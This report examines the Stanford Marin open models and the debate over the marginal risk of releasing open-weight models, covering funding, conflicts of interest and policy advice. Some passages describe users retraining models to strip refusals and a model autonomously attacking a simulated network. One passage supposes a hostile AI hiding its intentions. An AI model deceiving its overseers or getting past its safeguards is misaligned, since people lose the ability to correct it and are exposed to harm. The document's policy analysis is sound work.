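In 2025 Marin moved to Open Athena, a non-profit that aims to give academics access to leading AI. Its full-time staff grew from one to ten within about a year, according to the *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026). Its newer models are mixtures of experts, networks that contain many alternative blocks, called "experts", and use only a few of them for each token. Each answer therefore takes much less computation than if every block ran.

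The team released the first of these, Snowball, on 29 October 2026. It has 67 billion parameters and uses about 2 billion of them for each token. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that Snowball beat Marin 32B with a tenth of the training computation. It places Snowball level with GPT-OSS, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, and nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. The comparison with GPT-OSS is fair, since Snowball's average rank among its peers was 8.13 and GPT-OSS's was 8.93, and the test the team used treats differences of less than about four as noise.

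The next model, Marin 535B, is much larger, with 535 billion parameters, of which it uses about 23 billion for each token. Training started in August 2026 on 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) gives 5 November as the date it finished pretraining on 18 trillion tokens. The model still needs post-training to teach it to follow instructions and use tools, and no finished version is known to have been released.

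Before the run, the team published a forecast of how well the model would predict text. They trained four small models, from 1.6 billion to 27.7 billion parameters, and extrapolated the trend to the full-size model. According to *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, these trials used about 1 per cent as much computation as the main run. The trials also revealed a fault that could have ruined the main run, and the team fixed it in time. For two earlier mixture-of-experts models, including Snowball, the final loss was within 1 per cent of the forecast.

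This is an unusually open test of whether anyone can predict the result of a large training run. But the forecast covers the model's loss, or average error in predicting text, which falls smoothly as models grow. Particular abilities can still appear suddenly, as Steinhardt had warned, so an accurate forecast of Marin 535B's loss would not show what the model can do.

### Safety testing before release

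The group did little safety testing of the models it released. The Alpaca team tested its model informally and found that it made things up and could write convincing misinformation. The team listed red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, as future work. The Marin team states on the model cards for Marin 8B and Marin 32B that neither model had any safety tuning or evaluation. It advises caution and says the models are not meant to act fully on their own.

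The group could easily have done more safety testing. It had built both HELM Safety and Cybench, which were six and nine months old when Marin 8B came out, and it asks companies about such tests in its transparency index. The best defence is that the Marin models were weak for their time. Anyone who wanted to misuse an 8-billion-parameter model could already download Llama 3.1, and Marin 32B was no better overall than several open-weight rivals.

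That defence gets weaker as Marin's models improve. Outside contributors have already trained versions of Snowball to work as coding agents, and it is unclear whether anyone tested it for dangerous abilities first. Dial lists three goals for the 535B run: to build the best possible model by December, to show that the team can reliably train large mixture-of-experts models, and to provide a base for research on later training. None is about safety, though the third could help safety researchers who want a large model to experiment on.

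Other developers of open-weight models have been more careful. Thinking Machines released two such models in 2026, and its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the company tests a model's safety and considers whether defenders are ready for it. The company favours releasing models in stages because nobody can recall weights once they are public.

### Who paid

The Alpaca team thanks Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and the Stanford natural language processing group. For both Marin 8B and Marin 32B, the Marin team thanks only Google's TPU Research Cloud, which lent it Google's AI chips. Neither team thanks Open Philanthropy for funding these models. It is unclear who paid for Levanter.

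The money could still have helped indirectly. Liang's second Open Philanthropy grant was running when the group made Alpaca and Levanter and started Marin, so it may have paid for some of his time. Hashimoto, another Alpaca author, had a share of Open Philanthropy's 2022 funding for alignment work. There is no evidence that either grant paid for a model.

By 2026 Marin had much larger backers. Open Athena employs all of Marin's full-time engineers. The foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori provided the chips for the 535B run, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Google and Nvidia both gain when more people train models on their chips, but Marin publishes its data, code and logs, so outsiders can check its work more easily than they can check most sponsored research.

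### Liang's companies

Liang has a financial interest in open models. In 2022 he co-founded Together AI, which sells computing for training and running them, so it can earn more when good open models are available. He also co-founded Simile, a start-up that uses AI to simulate how people behave and has a less obvious connection to open models. Earlier, he was chief scientist of Semantic Machines, a conversational AI company that Microsoft bought in 2018.

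The 2025 paper on the transparency index disclosed Liang's role at Together, but his profiles at Stanford University and Schmidt Sciences mention no companies. HELM's team also ran the open models on machines that Together had linked, so the group was relying on a company its director had helped to found.

None of this shows that the business shaped the research. Liang was promoting reproducible science before Together existed, for instance through CodaLab Worksheets, a system for publishing code, data and results together. Marin's computing came from Google and the Huang Foundation, not from Together. But Liang is one of the best-known academic supporters of open models, and a policymaker reading his university profile would not learn that he has a stake in a company that sells services for such models.

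## The argument over the risks of open models

Liang's group has defended open models in research papers and in advice to the US government. Its main argument is about marginal risk, the danger a released model adds beyond what closed models and older tools such as web search already make possible. The group thinks that for most kinds of misuse nobody has shown this added danger to be large. Critics answer that nobody can take back a released model, and that the models are quickly getting stronger.

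### The 2022 proposal for gradual release

The group's earliest proposal was more cautious than its later ones. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues objected that each developer was setting its own rules for release. EleutherAI and Meta favoured publishing weights, OpenAI let the public use its models only through its own service, and Google had published only a paper about its largest model. Liang and colleagues thought a single developer could do serious harm by releasing a dangerous model, and that nobody knew how capable the next models would be.

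Liang and colleagues treated release as a series of choices about what to share (a paper, the code, the data, the weights, or only the use of the model through a service) and with whom (trusted colleagues, approved applicants or everyone). They wanted access to widen in stages, and only after outsiders had had time to study the model and it had met a safety standard. They also warned that guarding the weights may not be enough, because a group with enough money could in principle rebuild a model from a detailed paper.

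A review board would help to make these decisions. Researchers seeking access would send the board two or three pages on the purpose and possible harms of their work. At least three reviewers, one of them from the developer, would judge the request. The developer would have the final say, but others could see when it went against the board's advice. Nobody appears to have set up such a board.

The plan covered access for researchers, not products for the public, so it does not directly contradict what the group said later. But its reasoning was precautionary. Liang and colleagues wrote that decisions should take account of "what could exist in the future", and that a policy of releasing every model might be acceptable in 2022 but wrong a few years later.

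### Marginal risk, step by step

In a June 2023 submission, the group advised the US government to encourage research on guardrails for open-source models (Stanford HAI, 2023). A policy brief that December instead asked people to compare the risks of open models with those of closed models and existing technology, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024).

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Its 25 authors include Liang and people at Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, all of which release open models. The paper names Together, the company Liang co-founded, as a place to run such models, and lists only Stanford as his affiliation.

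Kapoor and colleagues use "open" to mean open-weight. People can modify such a model, and its developer can't withdraw it or see what they do with it.

The method has six steps. One of the threats that Kapoor and colleagues looked at was spear phishing, in which a scammer sends an email that seems to be written for one particular person. Applied to that threat, the steps are:

1. **Name the threat and the attacker.** A scammer with few skills plans the fraud and has a language model write the emails.
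2. **Estimate the risk without open models.** Scammers already send personalised emails, so the analyst needs to know how many people they fool and how much harm they do.
3. **Assess the existing defences.** Email services and operating systems filter suspicious messages, whether a person or a model wrote them.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** An open model matters if it helps scammers get past the filters, or to fool more people than they could by writing the emails themselves or using a closed model.
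5. **Ask how easily defenders could adapt.** They might use AI to detect the new messages, for example.
6. **State the assumptions.** The answer may depend on filters continuing to work, or on how cheap it already is to write a convincing email.

An invented example shows why the comparison matters. Suppose scammers send a million emails, filters let 2 per cent through, and 1 per cent of those fool the reader, making 200 victims. If an open model writes better emails and 1.5 per cent of those that arrive succeed, there are 300 victims, 100 more than before. But perhaps the scammers could have got round a closed model's safeguards and fooled 1.4 per cent, or 280 people, in which case the open model adds only 20. If email services then improve their filters so that only 1.5 per cent of messages arrive, the number of victims falls to 225, or 25 more than at the start.

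The method prevents the serious mistake of blaming the open model for all 300 victims. But it doesn't settle which comparison is right, and in this example the number of victims attributed to the model varies between 20 and 100 depending on the choice.

Kapoor and colleagues also made preliminary assessments of two threats. They rated the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws as low. Hackers already had free tools for this, and ChatGPT and Meta's open Llama 2 both spotted the same flaw in a piece of code. A company that monitors its closed model can't easily tell a criminal's search from a security engineer's. Defenders can also use the models, and have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

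The result was very different for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made these with Photoshop, but they can adapt an open image model to depict a specific person, and anyone can use the adapted version with little skill. Some of these models run on a phone. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and the defences weak, which shows that the method does not always favour openness.

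### Grades for seven earlier studies

Kapoor and colleagues then used the six steps to grade earlier research on misuse. They chose one study for each of seven threats and found the analysis incomplete in six. The table shows how each study did on the fourth step, with an example of what Kapoor and colleagues thought was missing.

| Threat | Evidence that open models add risk | Something the study left out |
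|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing | Absent | How well email services already stop it |
| Malware | Absent | How common such attacks already are |
| Disinformation | Absent | Whether cheaper text changes anyone's mind |
| Biological weapons | Absent | What people can already find on the internet |
| Voice-cloning scams | Partial | How much harm such scams already do |
| Intimate images without consent | Partial | A comparison with closed models |
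| Child sexual abuse images | Clear | Nothing major |

These grades are better evidence about the research than about the danger. Kapoor and colleagues said that an incomplete study was not necessarily flawed, and they had not required the studies to compare open models with anything else. Several studies were therefore likely to fail the fourth step, because they were designed to answer a different question. One study per threat is also a small sample.

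On biological weapons, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not give people significantly better access than the internet to the information needed for an attack. Those studies are now almost three years old, which is a long time in this field.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and can't deal with dangers that nobody has thought of. It also covers only deliberate misuse, and a footnote excludes "speculative AI takeover scenarios". The group's 2021 report had discussed how foundation models might come to pursue harmful goals, the risk that many people in AI safety worry about most.

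### The group's advice to the US government

President Biden's 2023 executive order required the Commerce Department to report on models with widely available weights, a task that went to its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). In March 2024, Stanford HAI (2024) published a response signed by Liang and 20 others in a personal capacity. They said the NTIA did not have enough evidence to make a decisive recommendation on the risks, except on sexual images of children and of people who had not consented, where the danger already appeared significant. For other risks, they wrote, the government should base requirements for developers on "substantial empirical evidence".

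They thought it was often best to intervene downstream of the model, for instance by making targets harder to attack or by tracing how people used the models. They also warned against making developers liable for what other people did with their models, since a developer of an open model has little control over that. They wanted the government to pay for research on the risks of both open and closed models.

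Other groups adopted the same test. *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024) cites the Kapoor paper and argues that policy should rest on clear evidence of marginal risk. According to Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, the NTIA concluded in July 2024 that there was too little evidence to justify restrictions, and recommended that the government monitor the marginal risks. The NTIA's conclusion closely matches what the Stanford group, among many others, had asked for.

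The group returned to the subject that September in its comments on the US AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines on misuse. In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024), the group supported them overall but asked the institute to state that the guidelines should not discourage open releases "absent evidence of marginal risk". Most of the response is about better testing. The group wanted developers to publish enough detail for others to repeat their safety tests, and to protect outside researchers who test models in good faith.

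It also repeated its earlier warning that a test can understate what a model can do, and advised developers to keep reassessing the risks after release. This advice is good but much less useful for open models. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its closed model can add safeguards or switch the model off, while the developer of an open model can only warn people.

### The case against releasing weights

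Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made an influential early case for caution in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that open release allows outside oversight, speeds up progress and spreads control over AI, but they worried about the growing potential for misuse and looked for other ways to get the same benefits. Kapoor and colleagues graded the paper for its discussion of malware.

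Developers cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them, and two early cases show how little control they keep. In August 2022, Stability AI published the image model Stable Diffusion with a filter against sexual images. Users bypassed the filter, and pornography made with versions of the model soon spread online. In March 2023, the weights of LLaMA leaked soon after Meta made them available to researchers. Kapoor and colleagues themselves describe both cases.

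The safeguards inside a model are no more secure than a filter. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train them further, and researchers have found that a small amount of extra training can undo the refusals. The talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* describes open models that people have deliberately retrained to have no safeguards.

Critics worry most about future models. In July 2026 Anthropic published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that attackers may have a large advantage over defenders in biology. A sufficiently capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, whereas developing and distributing a defence would take years. If that is right, the marginal risk of an open model could be small for a long time and then become enormous within one or two generations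 of models.

The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause roughly 100,000 deaths in expectation. This figure is an average over possible futures, so it need not describe the most likely one. For example, a 1 per cent chance of an attack that killed ten million people would also give an expected 100,000 deaths.

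The marginal-risk test is weakest against this kind of danger, because the clearest evidence would be an attack. It can also let risk build up gradually. If each new open model added 20 phishing victims compared with the one before, every release would look almost harmless, but ten releases would add 200 victims. An analyst can avoid this by always comparing each release with a world without open models, but Kapoor and colleagues did not specify which baseline to use.

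Amodei opposed a ban on open models. He said that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, and that stopping American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop criminals. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain if strong open models became scarce, but the tests would apply to its own models too.

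In 2022, Liang and colleagues suggested staged release with safety conditions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar system of tiers, in which a model's degree of openness depends on how safe its developer has shown it to be.

### What openness gives in return

The strongest reply is that safety research needs open models. Kapoor and colleagues list research on how models work internally, on watermarking their text, and on how easily someone can remove their safeguards. One study on their list found attacks on open models that also worked on closed ones. This can help developers fix weaknesses in closed models, but criminals can also practise on an open model before they attack a closed one.

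Some of this research requires more than a model's weights. Tracing the source of a model's biases, for example, also takes its training data, so the argument from research is stronger for Marin than for a company that releases only weights.

Openness also spreads power over what a model may say and do. The developer of a closed model decides this for all its users, while people who have the weights can decide for themselves. Kapoor and colleagues also expected more competition among companies that build applications, and more variety in how those applications behave. The March 2024 submission was more guarded about variety, because most of those companies rely on the same few open models. Its signatories also doubted that open models would reduce chipmakers' dominance.

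Closed models also cause harm. Their safeguards can fail, and the group pointed to nonconsensual intimate images that people had made with closed models. In July 2026, OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face, which used an open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks that systems that stop one such attack can hold off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, calls this overstated. He says ransomware gangs can change their methods in a week, faster than hospitals can.

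That disagreement was at the centre of a public dispute in the summer of 2026. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had come close to the best American models. According to GZERO Media's *Open vs closed*, the White House was considering rules that would stop Americans from using Chinese models without a licence. Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter that compares open models to the open-source software that much of the world's computing depends on. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

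Amodei agreed with the letter that open models increase competition and give customers more control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and that the question should be settled by testing. Many of the companies that signed the letter have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them.

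### How far behind are open models?

If open models were many years behind closed ones, defenders would have plenty of time to prepare for whatever open models could do. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and UK AISI have both measured the lag, and *How far behind are open models* measures it too. Epoch AI's figure for hacking comes from *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings.

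| What the researchers compared | Source | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| 70 narrow hacking tasks | UK AISI | 4 to 5 months |
| An index of hacking ability, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models* | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models* | 8 to 10 months |

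The longer lag on private benchmarks may be more realistic, since models can't have seen the questions in training. UK AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months on hacking in 2025, so the gap on its tests seems to be closing. All the estimates are under a year, so if the lag holds, most things a closed model can do in December 2026 will be available to anyone with enough computing power before the end of 2027.

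CAISI tested Kimi K3's practical ability to attack a simulated company network, which had no one defending it and in which the designers had deliberately left a path for the attacker. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on its own in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. Because there were only ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. CAISI concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

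This weakens one of the group's conclusions from 2024. Kapoor and colleagues had called the marginal risk from automated searches for flaws low, explicitly assuming that stronger models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. The CAISI test does not prove that this balance has changed, and breaking into a network is a broader task than finding a flaw. But free tools of the kind Kapoor and colleagues used for comparison can't plan and carry out a whole attack, so an open model now adds an ability those tools lack. The added risk compared with closed models is smaller, because criminals can sometimes misuse those too.

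### What the evidence can settle

Both sides accept that nobody can take back published weights and that people can remove a model's safeguards. They also accept that open image models have made it much easier to produce sexual images of children and of people who did not consent. The group acknowledged this in 2024, and the speaker in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* calls it one of the first areas where AI has done widespread harm. Both sides also agree that open language models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, and that at least one can attack a poorly defended network.

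Evidence could settle some of the remaining questions fairly soon. Researchers can measure whether access to an open model makes hospitals or small companies safer or less safe. They can also give volunteers a harmless biology task that resembles a dangerous one, and compare those who have an open model with those who have only the internet. They would have to repeat these tests for each generation of models, because a result for one model is weak evidence about a much stronger successor.

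Other questions depend on forecasts. Nobody knows whether a future model will let an amateur make a pandemic virus, how many people would try, or whether the lag will stay the same. Methods that make open models safer might also change the answer, and Amodei calls recent research on modular training by Anthropic and AE Studio promising. People can agree on every fact about current models and still disagree about whether to release the next one, because their forecasts differ.

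Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on a blog that many people in AI safety read, argues for waiting. Its author expects AI to make crime gradually worse, so a first serious incident will push governments to act before a catastrophe. AI takeover is different because a hostile system would hide its intentions, but the author thinks closed models about six months ahead of open ones would give time to prepare, if their developers had learned to control them. The author admits that AI might improve so fast that a large biological attack becomes possible before any small one has happened.

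Waiting for a first incident before banning open models has a further weakness. The ban could stop new releases, but criminals would keep every model they had already downloaded. Waiting is therefore much safer for hacking, where companies can repair their systems afterwards, than for biology, where one attack might be catastrophic.

The essay also reports that most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral on open weights. Its author knew of none that had made opposing open weights central to its campaigning. Some have proposed rules that would make open release of the strongest models impossible, but they treat this as a side effect.

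### Did the group change its mind?

Since 2024, members of the group have paid more attention to the difficulty of managing these risks. Bommasani, Klyman and Shayne Longpre, who all worked on the Kapoor paper, also co-wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2025). Their co-authors included Seger, whose study they had marked down, and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. They wrote that open models allow more open research and testing, but that the risks are hard to manage, partly because people can modify the models. This is consistent with the 2024 position, which also described modification as a distinctive property of open models, but it shifts attention from whether the risks have been proved to how developers could reduce them.

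Liang does not appear to have commented publicly on the 2026 dispute. He has continued to build fully open models, which suggests he still thinks the benefits of releasing models like Marin outweigh the risks, but these are much less capable than the ones that worry Amodei.

James Landay directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which includes the centre run by Liang's group, but he does not speak for the group. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), he called open weights "open distribution" and asked developers to publish their training data and code as well. He thought closed AI would leave a few companies to decide who gets access, at what price and with whose values. He cited a US government order that had forced Anthropic to take two of its models offline, cutting off the people who relied on them. The article discusses the dangers of closed AI in some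 detail, but not how people might misuse a fully open model.

### What Open Philanthropy has said

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have taken a general position on open weights. Its clearest statement is in its explanation of its 2017 grant to OpenAI, which had stressed the importance of distributing AI widely when it launched. Open Philanthropy wrote that it disagreed with how OpenAI had described the risks and the best ways to reduce them. It thought wide distribution might be a promising way to reduce the risks, but that the opposite might also be true.

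That statement is almost ten years old and was about AI in general, at a time when no one could download a capable language model. It is not evidence of what the funder now thinks about a model like Kimi K3.

The grants to Liang do not fill the gap, since Open Philanthropy funded him despite its staff's disagreements with him. The Kapoor paper acknowledges funding from Schmidt Futures, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and a Stanford programme. It does not mention Open Philanthropy, although Liang's second research grant was running at the time.
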